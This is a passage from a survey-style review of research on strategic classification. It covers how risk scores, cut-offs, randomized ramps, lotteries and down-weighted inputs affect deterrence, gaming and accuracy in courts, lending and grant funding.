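In *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020) asked which rule gives people the strongest incentive not to offend. In their model, a court sees noisy evidence about each person and decides whether to punish. People weigh the gain from a crime against their legal alternative and the added chance of punishment. Some groups have worse legal alternatives, such as fewer jobs, so they offend more often. Among people who made the same choice about offending, the evidence looks the same across groups.

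The court minimizes crime by maximizing how much offending raises a person's chance of punishment. It should therefore punish whenever the evidence is more likely if the person offended than if they did not. This test does not depend on how often a group offends, so the court should use the same threshold of evidence for everyone. Each group then has the same rates of wrongful punishment and wrongful release. Replacing this sharp threshold with a smooth one would weaken the deterrent somewhat.

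Suppose the evidence averages 0 for innocent people and 1 for offenders, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The best threshold is 0.5. The court then punishes 69% of offenders and 31% of innocent people, so committing a crime raises the chance of punishment by 38 percentage points.

A court that wants to be right as often as possible would use the group's crime rate as well. Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of another offend, and the court punishes anyone who is more likely than not to be guilty. It needs evidence of 1.9 to punish a member of the first group but only 0.9 to punish a member of the second. Committing a crime then raises the chance of punishment by only 16 percentage points in the first group and 36 in the second. The court also punishes 18% of innocent people in the second group, compared with 3% in the first. Jung and colleagues explain that using the group's crime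 rate makes predictions of guilt more accurate but weakens the link between what people do and what happens to them, because people cannot control their group's crime rate.

The same reasoning counts against static items that a person never chose. A young defendant cannot change his age, so points for age improve the prediction without giving him a reason to behave. But the prospect of points for a conviction may have deterred some people from offending.

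A serious limitation of the result is that Jung and colleagues count only crimes, giving no weight to the 31% of innocent people their court punishes. A court that also tried to avoid punishing the innocent would need stronger evidence and would have to accept more crime. The result also depends on the evidence working equally well for every group. If police records are more reliable for one group than for another, the rule that minimizes crime will generally produce error rates that differ between groups. It is less of a problem if police search groups at different rates, since the error rates among the people they search should still be equal. But officers who care only about successful searches will, under some conditions, divide their time in the way that leads to the most crime.

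### Fairness when behavior responds

ProPublica argued that COMPAS was unfair because it wrongly labeled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Earlier theorems had shown that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates.

Those theorems hold people's behavior fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* lets behavior respond and lets the institution choose the stakes. The institution first makes the two groups' error rates equal, partly by adding chance to its decisions, and then sets the stakes for each group so that equal shares comply. Both standards then hold, but the same decision may have to bring a larger reward or a heavier penalty for one group.

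Whether the stakes must differ depends on what complying costs people. The paper works through three pairs of groups:

| Costs of complying | Would comply without any incentive | Comply with the chosen stakes | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher throughout the second group | 50% and 16% | 50% and 50% | Larger for the second group |
| Higher on average in the second group, more varied in the first | 50% and 16% | 84% and 84% | Equal |
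| Lower on average in the second group, more varied in the first | 50% and 84% | 16% and 16% | Equal, but people lose by complying |

The second case is the best. A strong enough incentive gets most of the second group to comply, but the first group includes people whose costs of complying are so high that the incentive barely affects them. The two groups' compliance rates are equal at 84%. In the third case, equal stakes can bring these rates together only by rewarding people for not complying. The paper calls a rule's incentives aligned if the rule never reduces compliance in any group, so the incentives in the third case are not aligned.

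Governments already vary some stakes, for example by scaling fines to income. An American court could hardly give people of different races different consequences for the same risk class, so the first case is mostly useful for showing what is lost under equal treatment.

### When the most accurate rule rewards worse evidence

A designer who cares only about accuracy might want people to stop complying. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, gives an example. The good class is worth 5 units. Complying costs 0.75 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so 23% of people would comply without any incentive. Each person then produces noisy evidence of good behavior, which averages 1 for compliers and 0 for everyone else, again with a standard deviation of 1. (Higher is better here, unlike with a risk score.)

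The ordinary rule gives the good class to people with strong evidence, and the reversed rule gives it to people with very weak evidence. Penn compared the most accurate version of each:

| | Ordinary rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the good class | Evidence above −0.1 | Evidence below −1.4 |
| Compliers who get it | 86% | 1% |
| Non-compliers who get it | 54% | 8% |
| People who comply | 81% | 13% |
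| Accuracy | 0.787 | 0.801 |

The incentive formula explains the compliance rates. Under the ordinary rule, complying raises the chance of the good class by 32 or 33 points, which is worth about 1.6 units. Under the reversed rule, complying lowers that chance by 7 points, a loss of about 0.36 units, so even some people who would have complied without a reward do not.

The reversed rule is more accurate because it makes people behave more alike. Classifying people is hardest when half of them comply and easiest when nearly everyone does the same thing. If the designer denied the good class to everyone, people would have no incentive either way, 23% would comply, and the designer would be right about the other 77%. The reversed rule instead gives the good class to a few people with terrible evidence, nearly all of whom do not deserve it. Those mistakes reduce accuracy by about 7 points. But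 the chance of getting the good class this way persuades about 10% of the population to stop complying, and the designer correctly classifies almost all of them as non-compliers.

For a court, this would mean releasing only the defendants with the worst risk scores, which would encourage crime in order to predict it better. Nobody would knowingly adopt such a policy, but it shows that a highly accurate rule can fail to encourage people to obey the law.

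*Classification in Equilibrium* extends the result to many other goals and to institutions that can give the good class to only a limited number of people. If people can only comply or not, the best rule always has a single threshold, but the threshold may be reversed. In one example, the ordinary rule is 85% accurate and 91% of people comply, while the reversed rule is 87% accurate and 7% comply. A reversed rule is most tempting where few people would comply without an incentive, and in this example only 16% would. A designer who classifies two groups separately might therefore use an ordinary rule for one and a reversed rule for the other. Penn and Patty (2025) warn in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes* that pursuing accuracy could in this way encourage one group to obey the law and discourage another.

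These results are theoretical, and neither paper reports a real agency that used a reversed rule. To design such a rule, an agency would have to know how burdensome complying is for people and how they would respond. Developers usually fit risk scores to old cases, where the new rule could not have changed anyone's behavior, so they would have no reason to reverse it. The danger is greater with a system that keeps adjusting its own rule to improve its measured accuracy, because it could move toward a reversed rule without anyone intending it.

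### Goals that rule out a reversed threshold

The designer's goal determines whether a reversed rule can ever be best. *Classification in Equilibrium* describes a goal by the value the designer puts on each of four outcomes: a complier or a non-complier, who gets the good or the bad class. A reversed threshold is never best if the goal meets these conditions:

- Among people who get the good class, the designer would rather have compliers than non-compliers.
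- Among people who get the bad class, the designer would also rather have compliers than non-compliers.
- The designer does not prefer wrong decisions to right ones for both kinds of people.

Accuracy fails the second condition because denying someone the good class is correct only if that person didn't comply. Once the designer has denied someone, accuracy is therefore higher if that person broke the law. A designer who wants as many people as possible to comply meets all three conditions, and so does one who wants to give the good class only to people whose chance of having complied is above some fixed level, such as 80%. A lender who wants accurate decisions and a lender who wants 80% of approved loans repaid may use the same data and often the same cut-off, but only the second can be sure that the best rule never discourages repayment.

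The conditions also cannot be loosened any further. For each one, the paper constructs a case in which violating it makes a reversed threshold best. A court could meet the second condition by counting a crime as a loss even when its risk score correctly predicted it.

### Cheating and rules with two cuts

These guarantees apply when people can only comply or not comply. *Classification in Equilibrium* adds a third option, cheating, which produces better evidence at a fraction of the cost of complying. With cheating possible and noise from a common distribution, such as the normal, the best rule has one or two cutoffs. A rule with two cutoffs treats people in a middle band differently from people on both sides of it, so it is not monotone.

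In one example, cheating costs 40% as much as complying and produces evidence almost as good. The evidence averages 2 for compliers, 1.75 for cheats and 0 for people who do neither.

| | One cut at 1.11 | Two cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the bad class | Evidence below 1.11 | Evidence between −0.04 and 1.28 |
| Accuracy | 61% | 62% |
| People who comply | 65% | 63% |
| People who cheat | 35% | 21% |

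With one cutoff, a person who neither complies nor cheats has a 13% chance of getting the good class, compared with 74% for a person who cheats, so everyone who does not comply cheats. With two cutoffs, very weak evidence also earns the good class, which raises the chance to 58% for people who do neither and hardly changes it for people who cheat. Cheating now improves a person's chances much less, and 16% of people stop doing it. Their evidence no longer looks like a complier's, so the designer can tell them apart from compliers more often.

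The designer thus reduces gaming by rewarding people who make no effort. A prison that did this would give early release to the prisoners with the best and worst scores and keep the ones in the middle. A prisoner with a very bad score could lose early release by starting to improve.

A band can also increase cheating. In another example, where few people would comply without an incentive, the most accurate rule gives the good class only to people in a narrow middle band. Its accuracy is 88%, against 87% for the best single cut, which is reversed. But 18% of people cheat to land in the band, while almost nobody cheats under the single cut. Only 6.5% comply under either rule.

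Giving up a monotone rule improves accuracy only slightly wherever the two papers allow a comparison. In Penn's example, accuracy rises by 1.4 points and compliance falls by 68 points. In the example with 91% compliance, accuracy rises by 2 points and compliance falls by 84 points. In the first example with cheating, accuracy rises by 1 point.

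## Smoothed and randomised rules

A cut-off invites gaming because the point that crosses it affects the decision far more than any other. A court could spread that effect over several points by using a smoothed rule, under which a small change in the score produces only a small change in the decision or its probability. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest smoothed rule is a randomised one, which decides partly by chance, with probabilities that depend on the score.

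### A ramp in place of the jump

In the example with a cut-off of 60, the low-risk class is worth 10 units and each point off the score costs 2. The court now replaces the cut-off with a ramp from 57.5 to 62.5. Everyone below the ramp gets the low-risk class, and everyone above it gets the high-risk class. Along the ramp, the chance of the high-risk class rises by 20 percentage points per point of score, reaching 50% at 60.

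A person at 61 has a 70% chance of the high-risk class. Shedding one point would cut that to 50%, which is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 units and costs 2 units, so there is nothing to gain. Shedding two or three points is the same bargain. On a ramp w points wide, each point buys 10/w units, and gaming stops paying once

10 / w ≤ 2, so when w ≥ 5.

Nobody games their score under this rule, so the court sees true scores, but it still makes mistakes because it classifies borderline cases at random. If there are 100 people in each one-point band, 250 low-risk people score between 57.5 and 60. They have an average 25% chance of being put in the high-risk class, so the court misclassifies an average of 62.5 of them. It misclassifies equally many high-risk people between 60 and 62.5. That makes 125 mistakes, compared with 500 under a sharp cut-off at 60. People also spend nothing on gaming, compared with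 2,500 units under the sharp cut-off.

A ramp that is slightly too steep fails badly. On a ramp from 58 to 62, each point a person takes off their score gains them 2.5 units and uses up 2. Everyone with a true score between 58 and 63 therefore lowers their score to 58, and 300 high-risk people get the low-risk class. A ramp that is wider than necessary also adds mistakes, because a ramp of width w that stops gaming misclassifies as many people as there are in w/4 points of the score.

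In this example, the strict cut-off of 55 makes no mistakes, so it is more accurate than any ramp. But low-risk people have to spend 2,500 units to get past it, and a court that cares about that spending as well as accuracy may prefer the ramp.

### The most efficient rule

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, studied this choice for decisions based on a single score. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the cost to qualified people of changing their scores, where a cost equal to the full value of the better class counts as much as one wrong decision. They prove that there is always a most efficient rule under which nobody gains by changing their score. Under such a rule, moving to a higher score never raises the chance of being placed in the better class by more than the cost of the move, measured as a fraction of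 that class's value.

The proof starts from any rule and what each person would do under it. A new rule then gives each person, without any gaming, a chance of the better class whose value equals their net gain under the old rule. Suppose the cut-off is 57.5 and the better class is worth 10 units. A low-risk person at 59 would give up 3 units to get that class, so the new rule gives them a 70% chance of it. A high-risk person at 61 would give up 7 units, so they get a 30% chance. Doing this for everyone turns the cut-off into the ramp from 57.5 to 62.5. On average everyone does as well as before, and the court makes 125 mistakes instead of 250.

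Which rule is better depends on how much weight the court gives to spending. In the example, 2,500 units of spending count as much as 250 low-risk classifications, so the cut-off of 55 loses the equivalent of 250 classifications and the ramp loses 125. If the court gives spending less than half as much weight as accuracy, the strict cut-off is better. Braverman and Garg note that their theorem fails in general when spending counts for less than accuracy.

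### Where the ramp fails

Some people can lower their scores more easily than others, and the ramp has to be wide enough to deter those who find it easiest. Suppose one group loses only 1 unit for each point they shed. On the 5-point ramp, each point shed still gains them 2 units, so everyone in this group with a true score between 57.5 and 67.5 games down to 57.5. To stop them, the court needs a ramp from 55 to 65, which doubles the mistakes to 2.5 points' worth, including mistakes about people who would never have gamed.

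The ramp still prevents gaming when some people face a higher cost per point than expected. In the earlier example, where the poorer group pays 4 units per point, the best single cut-off misclassified 2.5 points' worth of people across two equally large groups, and a cut-off of 55 put all of those mistakes on the poorer group. The 5-point ramp also misclassifies 2.5 points' worth, but the mistakes are split equally between the groups and nobody pays to raise their score.

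The ramp also fails if the first small change is nearly free, such as getting a prepaid phone to improve an answer on COMPAS. Suppose the first point costs nothing and each further point costs 2 units. Everyone on the ramp then takes the free point, so the court treats a person whose true score is 61 as if it were 60. Mistakes rise only from 1.25 to 1.45 points' worth. The court could correct for this by lowering the ramp one point, but anyone who did not take the free point would then be up to 20 percentage points more likely to be classed as high-risk than an equally risky person who did.

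The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that moving in stages never costs less than moving directly. Here, two separate one-point changes would each be free, while a single two-point change would cost 2 units. In practice, some free changes are larger than one point. For example, a woman gains 3 points on PATTERN by joining the GED waiting list.

### Chance and noise

Randomising a rule helps most when the decision-maker cannot make it stricter. In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the people score 1 and do not deserve acceptance, and the other half score 2 and do. Moving from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. If the rule accepts only people at 2, everyone at 1 moves up, and the rule is right half the time. The decision-maker cannot raise the threshold because 2 is the highest possible score. A rule that also accepts half of the people at 1, chosen at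 random, removes their incentive to move and is right 75% of the time.

A randomised rule can be more accurate if it is not monotone. Suppose there are three equal groups, and only the top two deserve acceptance. Members of the bottom group can join the middle group for free, but reaching the top group costs 90% of what acceptance is worth. Consider a rule that accepts everyone in the top group, nobody in the middle group and 10% of the bottom group. The middle group pays to move up, while the 10% chance is just enough to keep the bottom group in place. This rule is right 97% of the time, whereas no monotone rule is right more than two thirds of the time. But once the middle group's spending is counted, the rule is no more efficient than accepting everyone.

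The main practical obstacle is that the decision-maker has a reason to break its promise to follow the random draw. If nobody games on the ramp, the court knows that a person measured at 59 is low-risk, so it would do better to ignore the draw and apply a cut-off of 60. Defendants who expect this will start gaming again. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this problem. Judges who already depart from recommendations would probably also depart from a draw they thought was wrong.

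One suggested way around the problem is to use noisy inputs. The court applies a fixed cut-off to an imprecise measurement of the score. A defendant can shift the true score but not the error, so each point of change raises the chance of passing without guaranteeing it. In the main example, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of about 2 points are enough to stop gaming. The court then misclassifies about 1.6 points' worth of people, slightly more than with the ramp. It has no reason to depart from the cut-off, because it never sees the true score.

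Noise can also make a rule fairer. Braverman and Garg consider two groups with identical qualifications but somewhat different gaming costs. The most accurate fixed cut-off is less accurate for the smaller group, whether its costs are higher or lower, because the cut-off mainly suits the larger group. With enough noise, nobody games and accuracy is the same for both groups. In one example with equally large groups, where one group's gaming cost per point is ten times the other's, noise also slightly improves overall accuracy.

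Noise and lotteries stop working if people can try again. A borrower rejected by chance at one lender can apply to another, just as loan officers could re-enter the same application. To prevent this, lenders would have to coordinate their approval odds, but each would rather use its own best cut-off.

### Mixing two rules

A court that draws a new cut-off between 57.5 and 62.5 for each defendant produces the same chances as the ramp. A randomised rule is therefore a mixture of fixed rules, and those rules can use different criteria. Geary and Gouk (2026) asked in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* when a mixture of two rules does better than the best fixed rule. In their model, the institution publishes both rules and the odds of each, then draws one rule for each person after that person has responded.

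Suppose a lender can test applicants' savings or their work history. A loan is worth 10 units to an applicant, and faking either test costs x. If the lender always tests savings, applicants fake that test whenever x is below 10. If a coin flip picks the test, faking one test gains 5 units on average for a cost of x, and faking both gains 10 for a cost of 2x. Applicants therefore fake both tests if x is below 5 and neither if x is above 5. The coin flip stops gaming only when x is between 5 and 10, because above 10 nobody would fake a test under either rule.

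Geary and Gouk call this effect deterrence and describe two others. In dilution, a person who can manage to pass either test but not both picks one and has a 50% chance of acceptance. In settling, a person who already passes one test honestly has a 50% chance and decides that gaming the other test to be sure of acceptance isn't worth it.

All three effects also hurt deserving people who fail one of the tests and would have gamed their way to the correct decision. A mixture therefore helps only if the people it holds back are mostly undeserving and the benefit outweighs any accuracy the lender loses by using rules other than its best one. The most promising mixtures combine two rules that are nearly as accurate as the best rule but that people would have to game in different ways.

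They tested this on public data about credit card fraud, borrowers in financial distress and house prices, using simulated people who responded perfectly. For each data set, they built a pool of decision trees of similar accuracy, tried 2,000 random pairs and compared the best pair with the best single tree. Depending on how hard gaming was, the pair's accuracy was higher by up to 0.13 for fraud, 0.08 for borrowers and 0.15 for houses. The advantage disappeared when gaming was very hard or very easy, and at one level of difficulty the pair did worse on the borrower data. Using more than two trees added little.

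A lender could also keep a single rule secret. On the fraud data, a secret tree at first did as well as the published mixture or better, but it fell behind once about 100 people had pooled their results. Learning the mixture helps people less, because they still cannot know which tree the lender will use. The lender has to draw the tree honestly, though, and Geary and Gouk suggest audited or publicly verifiable randomness.

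### Rules that learn as people arrive

An agency may not know in advance which rule is accurate. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies an agency that classifies people one at a time and learns after each decision whether it was right. The agency sees only the facts people present, which they may have changed, and people arrive in the worst possible order for the agency.

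Their method for a limited set of candidate rules occasionally accepts a person regardless of the facts. Nobody has a reason to game such a rule, so the agency sees the person's true facts and can discard every candidate that would have judged them wrongly. The rest of the time, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random. If there are n candidates, one of which is perfect, and T people, the number of mistakes grows roughly as √(T × log n). Trying the candidates one by one leads to at most about n mistakes. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 people, and ignoring constant factors, the randomized method makes about 260 mistakes, compared with up to 1,000 for the simpler one. With a million people, it makes about 2,600, so the simpler method is better. Hutton and colleagues prove that in the worst case no randomized method can avoid this limit over a long enough run.

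In their model, the agency shows each person the rule it has drawn before they respond. If it hides the draw, its mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of people. In the work on ramps and mixtures, the gain instead comes from hiding the draw. The two results are consistent because the ramp and mixture models assume that the decision-maker already knows the population, while the learning agency randomises mainly to learn about it.

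In court, accepting someone regardless of the facts would mean releasing some defendants whatever their score. This would also show how often the people a court normally detains would reoffend if released, but few judges would agree to it.

### Lotteries for grants

Some research funders use lotteries, in which a higher score is better. Typically they fund the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots among the rest with equal odds. The chance of funding still jumps at each edge of the middle group. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight proposals and two awards. One proposal wins outright and two others have a 50% chance each. If a fourth proposal gains a single point in review, it joins the draw and its chance rises from zero to a third, while the chances of the other two fall to a third.

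Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, gives a candidate with score u the chance

p = w × u + b,

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The funder chooses the slope w, and b then follows from the number of awards, because the chances have to add up to that number. In their example with four candidates and two awards, w is 2 and b is −0.6. The chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. The two candidates in the middle have scores of 0.4 and 0.7, so the funder gives up an average of 0.06 in total score compared with simply picking the top two.

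A flatter slope makes the chances steadier but gives more awards to weaker candidates. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no equally smooth rule can do much better in the worst case. They also used reviews from machine learning conferences to test two existing lottery designs for choosing oral presentations. Changing one review by one point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

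They do not model applicants who game, but their lottery is a ramp that moves with the competition. It prevents gaming on the same condition, that the effort or money needed to gain a point is worth at least as much as the extra chance of an award. If the number of awards is fixed and every candidate in the draw gains a point without effort or expense, b falls to compensate and nobody's odds change. A candidate who does not gain the point when the others do has lower odds.

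### Defendants

A lottery over detention is much harder to defend. On the ramp, two defendants with identical records and a score of 60 each have an even chance of detention, so one may go home while the other goes to jail. Braverman and Garg point out that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes, and Geary and Gouk acknowledge the same objection on grounds of fairness. The best reply is that a cut-off treats defendants at 59.9 and 60.1 in opposite ways although their risk hardly differs, whereas the ramp gives them nearly the same chance. That reply is stronger for grants than for jail, because a rejected researcher can apply again but a detained defendant cannot get the time back. The judge would also have only the draw to explain why identical defendants were treated differently.

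Graded conditions of release avoid this problem because the severity of the consequence rises with the score, rather than its probability, so defendants with the same measured score get the same treatment. A court could replace the single jump of 10 units with five steps of 2 units each, at scores of 56, 58, 60, 62 and 64. The steps might run from phone reminders through weekly check-ins to a curfew and then detention.

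Replacing the single cut-off with steps reduces the gain from gaming but does not stop it. Moving down one step is worth 2 units, so anyone less than 1 point above a step games the rule. With 100 people in each band, 500 people game it, the same number as with the single cut-off, but each moves down only one step and they spend 500 units in total instead of 2,500.

The last step is the problem because jail is far worse than the strictest form of release. If detention alone accounts for 6 of the 10 units, the gaming range above that step is still 3 points. A court could use a lottery for that step only, but that is where a lottery is hardest to justify. Graded conditions also burden people below 60 who would have had none under a sharp cut-off. That burden is hard to justify if the conditions do not reduce crime or missed court dates, and the evidence on whether closer supervision reduces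 reoffending is mixed.

Some courts already have milder versions of both ideas. Localities that use the PSA match its scores to conditions of release. In Kentucky, judges could depart from the recommendation, so getting below the cut-off improved a defendant's chances but did not decide the outcome. For defendants, the assignment of a judge works much like a lottery, and the New Jersey lawyers used adjournments to try to get a different judge.

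### What smoothing does to real improvement

A ramp, which raises the chance of a favourable decision gradually with the score, rewards a real point as much as a faked one, so a rule that makes gaming unprofitable can also make real improvement unprofitable. The incentive to obey the law equals the value of a low-risk classification multiplied by how much more likely people who obey the law are to receive it than people who offend. Smoothing weakens this incentive if it narrows that difference.

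Take the earlier court whose evidence averages 0 for innocent people and 1 for offenders, with a best cut-off of 0.5. The table shows what happens when the court replaces that cut-off with a ramp centered on 0.5, if nobody games and the low-risk class is worth 10 units:

| Width of the ramp | Offenders who get the high-risk class | Innocent people who get it | Incentive to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
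| 0 (sharp cut-off) | 69% | 31% | 3.8 units |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 3.3 units |
| 4 | 62% | 38% | 2.4 units |

Someone who gives up 3 units by obeying the law would obey under the first two rules but not under the third. Penn points out that only one rule gives the strongest possible incentive to obey, a sharp cut-off at the reading that people who offend and people who obey are equally likely to produce, so any smoothing there weakens the incentive. Smoothing can help slightly if the cut-off is in the wrong place. Offending raises the chance of being classed as high-risk by about 16 percentage points with a sharp cut-off at 1.9, and by about 17 with a ramp 2 wide around the same reading.

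*Classification in Equilibrium* also finds that the best rule needs no randomization when people can only obey or offend. Randomization is useful against faking, which is impossible in that model.

When people can fake, the ramp reduces the motivation to really improve by less than the table suggests. In the original example, with a sharp cut-off of 60, a person at 62 needs 4 units to reach the cut-off by gaming. If they really improved to 61, they would need only 2, so the real point saves them 2 units. A real point also brings 2 units on the 5-point ramp. No rule can make a real point worth more than 2 units to someone who can fake one with 2 units.

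People who will not or cannot game lose motivation under the ramp. An honest person at 62 who really improves by slightly more than two points gains 10 units under the cut-off but only about 4 on the ramp. However, the ramp gives a person at 59 a reason to keep improving, which the cut-off does not. Widening the ramp to 10 points to stop the lowest-cost gaming cuts the reward to 1 unit per point for everyone, so a treatment program that costs 1.5 units per point is no longer worthwhile.

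A designer can instead try to give more weight to the changes that lower real risk. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), rules trained to allow for improvement led to more real improvement than rules trained only to resist gaming on four of five data sets. If the designer cannot reliably learn which changes improve the outcome, the paper recommends the rule that treats them all as gaming.

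## Choosing, checking and hiding the inputs

A ramp or a lottery gives the same benefit for a faked point as for a real one. To treat faked and real points differently, an agency has to change the scoring itself. It can give some items less weight, look further back in time, check what people report, or keep the formula secret.

### Why an easily changed item should count for less

An ordinary model gives each item the weight that best predicted the outcome in old cases, where nobody had a reason to game the item. The weight doesn't depend on how easily people can change it.

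The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik explained in *Muddled Information* (2019) that gaming does damage when some people can game an item much more easily than others. The agency then cannot tell whether a good reading reflects low risk or an ability to game the item. If everyone raised the item by the same amount, the agency could subtract that amount and lose no information.

Take a lender that sets credit limits by looking at savings, where a higher reading is better for the borrower. Each extra dollar of true savings means that a borrower can safely repay one dollar more, and true savings have a standard deviation of $100. Borrowers can also make their savings look larger, for instance by holding a friend's money for a day. If each measured dollar raises the limit by a full dollar, the amount they add also has a standard deviation of $100 and is unrelated to what they really have.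 If the lender counts each dollar at a weight w below 1, borrowers have less reason to bother and add only w times as much. The lender's typical error is then

$100 × √((1 − w)² + w⁴).

The first term comes from giving true savings too little credit and the second from gaming.

| Weight on savings | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1, as in the old records | $100 |
| 0.68 | $56 |
| 0.59 | $54 |
| 0, savings ignored | $100 |

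Giving savings full weight does as badly here as ignoring them, and the best weight is 0.59. A lender that refits its model to each new batch of gamed data will move the weight from 1 to 0.5 to 0.8 and settle at 0.68. That is slightly worse than 0.59, because refitting takes the gaming as given, when a lower weight would reduce it. To stay at 0.59, the lender has to disregard the best fit to its own data, which would give a weight of 0.74. Frankel and Kartik make the general case for setting the weight below the best fit in a later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*.

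When a score uses several items, the lender can recover some of the accuracy it loses to gaming. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) shows that the most accurate score underweights some items relative to their predictive power and overweights others, so that it is still right on average. For example, the lender might give less weight to savings and more to years in the same job.

An item deserves more weight, however, if the people who can game it most easily also tend to be the better risks, because gaming is then a good sign. For example, a borrower who can raise $500 overnight may well be more likely to repay than one who can't.

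Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a rule with three items, one of them both the most predictive and the easiest to game. They chose the figures so that gaming would matter a great deal, and made it ten times easier for a random half of the people. The table gives the average squared error:

| Rule | On the data used to fit it | Once people respond |
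|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Refitted once | 1.9 | 1,491 |
| Refitted 1,000 times | 0.3 | 8,401 |
| Fitted to allow for gaming | 7.3 | 6.9 |

The refitted rules kept alternating between a high and a low weight on the easy item. Each did well on the data used to fit it but failed when people responded to it. The rule that allowed for gaming reduced the weight on the easy item from 3.0 to 0.3.

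### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues then tested the idea on 1,557 people in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that score them on how they use their phones, and some have learned which habits raise their scores. Bloomberg reported on a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to it. The experiment had three kinds of week:

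1. In some weeks people received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In others the app paid for a single behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. The responses showed how easily people could change each behavior.
3. In the last part, the app paid up to 1,000 shillings for being classed as a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. Some participants got a formula from an ordinary model and some got one adjusted for gaming. Some saw the formula, along with a calculator that showed what each change would earn, and some did not.

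The estimates from the second kind of week imply these responses to a reward of one cent per action:

| Behavior | Extra actions in a week |
|---|---|
| Sending a text | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 27 |
| Making a call | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 0.9 |
| Getting a text from one more person | 0.2 |

Averages over many calls hardly moved. People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior, as the theory requires. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could do so about twice as easily as someone at the 10th.

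For income, the ordinary model used outgoing texts, incoming texts and outgoing calls. The adjusted one cut the penalty for each outgoing text from about 0.4 cents to 0.1, dropped incoming texts and kept most of the weight on calls. The table shows how far the payments typically fell from what people should have received, averaged over income and the other traits that the app tried to guess:

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
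|---|---|---|
| No reward for gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people saw the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower. The gain for income alone was 5%, which could easily be chance.

This is good evidence that down-weighting works on real people, but weaker evidence of how much it would help elsewhere. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so most of the error had nothing to do with gaming. The researchers' model ranked the rules correctly but overstated how badly the ordinary one would do once people saw it, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. The prize was also at most about $10, but someone facing jail would try harder, and nobody knows whether the inputs would be as hard for them to change.

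A court could hardly pay defendants to change their answers to learn how easy that is, but it could ask people who know the system. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report asking 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs of changing behavior. They still found that a rule built on the guesses would achieve about four fifths of the predicted gain for income, though none for intelligence. Rough guesses by pretrial officers and defense lawyers might therefore be better than assuming that no item can be gamed.

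### The price of relying on fixed facts

The simplest remedy is to drop the inputs that people can easily change. When Björkegren and colleagues tried this on the Kenyan data, the rules became harder to game but sometimes less accurate. In the extreme case, none of the remaining inputs predicted well enough to use.

Applied fully, this remedy produces a score made only of static items. Nobody can game or improve a PSA score between arrest and hearing. People already in the system can lower a static score only by growing older or waiting for old events to drop out of the count. Some prisoners already cannot reach a low-risk class under PATTERN, and many more would be unable to if the score left out courses and work. Static items also carry forward the effects of what a prosecutor, a lawyer or a police patrol did years ago.

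Giving an item less weight has the same drawback as dropping it, but to a lesser degree. Suppose the Bureau of Prisons decided that short courses earned points too easily, and halved the points for all courses. The 34-year-old woman with a general score of 42, who currently needs two courses to get down to 38, would then need eleven. So would a woman who had truly changed. Because an item's weight rewards real improvement as well as faking, an item like residential drug treatment, which takes months and might lower the real risk, is worth keeping at a higher weight than its resistance to gaming alone would justify.

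### Looking at past scores

A lender or court can look at earlier scores as well as the latest one. Hu, Huang and Simonov want mortgage borrowers to have been above the minimum score for a long time, because borrowers who had just moved up a band fell behind on payments more often than others with the same score.

The proposal works because some kinds of gaming have to be kept up, whereas a real change may last by itself. In the example with a cut-off of 60, being in the low class is worth 10 units of effort, and lowering the score by a point takes 2, whether the change is fake or real. If the court assesses people once, those with true scores up to 65 will fake a score below the cut-off. If it requires a score below 60 at two assessments and the faking has to be repeated, each point takes 4 units, so only people within 2.5 points of the cut-off will fake. With five assessments, the range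 shrinks to 1 point. Someone who gives up drugs for good makes the effort of 2 units a point only once, so doing it is still worthwhile from a score of 64. A single assessment could not separate this person from someone faking, because the fake and real changes look alike and take the same effort.

Requiring repeated low scores adds little protection when the effect of gaming lasts. PATTERN requires two low results in a row, but a short course stays on the record, so a prisoner who took it for the points passes both assessments with no further effort. The rule is better at catching someone who behaves well only for a few months before an assessment.

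It also matters whether the lender looks up old scores or reconstructs them from the current file. A borrower who rents a place on a stranger's credit card can add many years of good payments to their file at once. A score for two years ago would include the card if it were rebuilt from that file, but not if the lender or bureau had saved it at the time.

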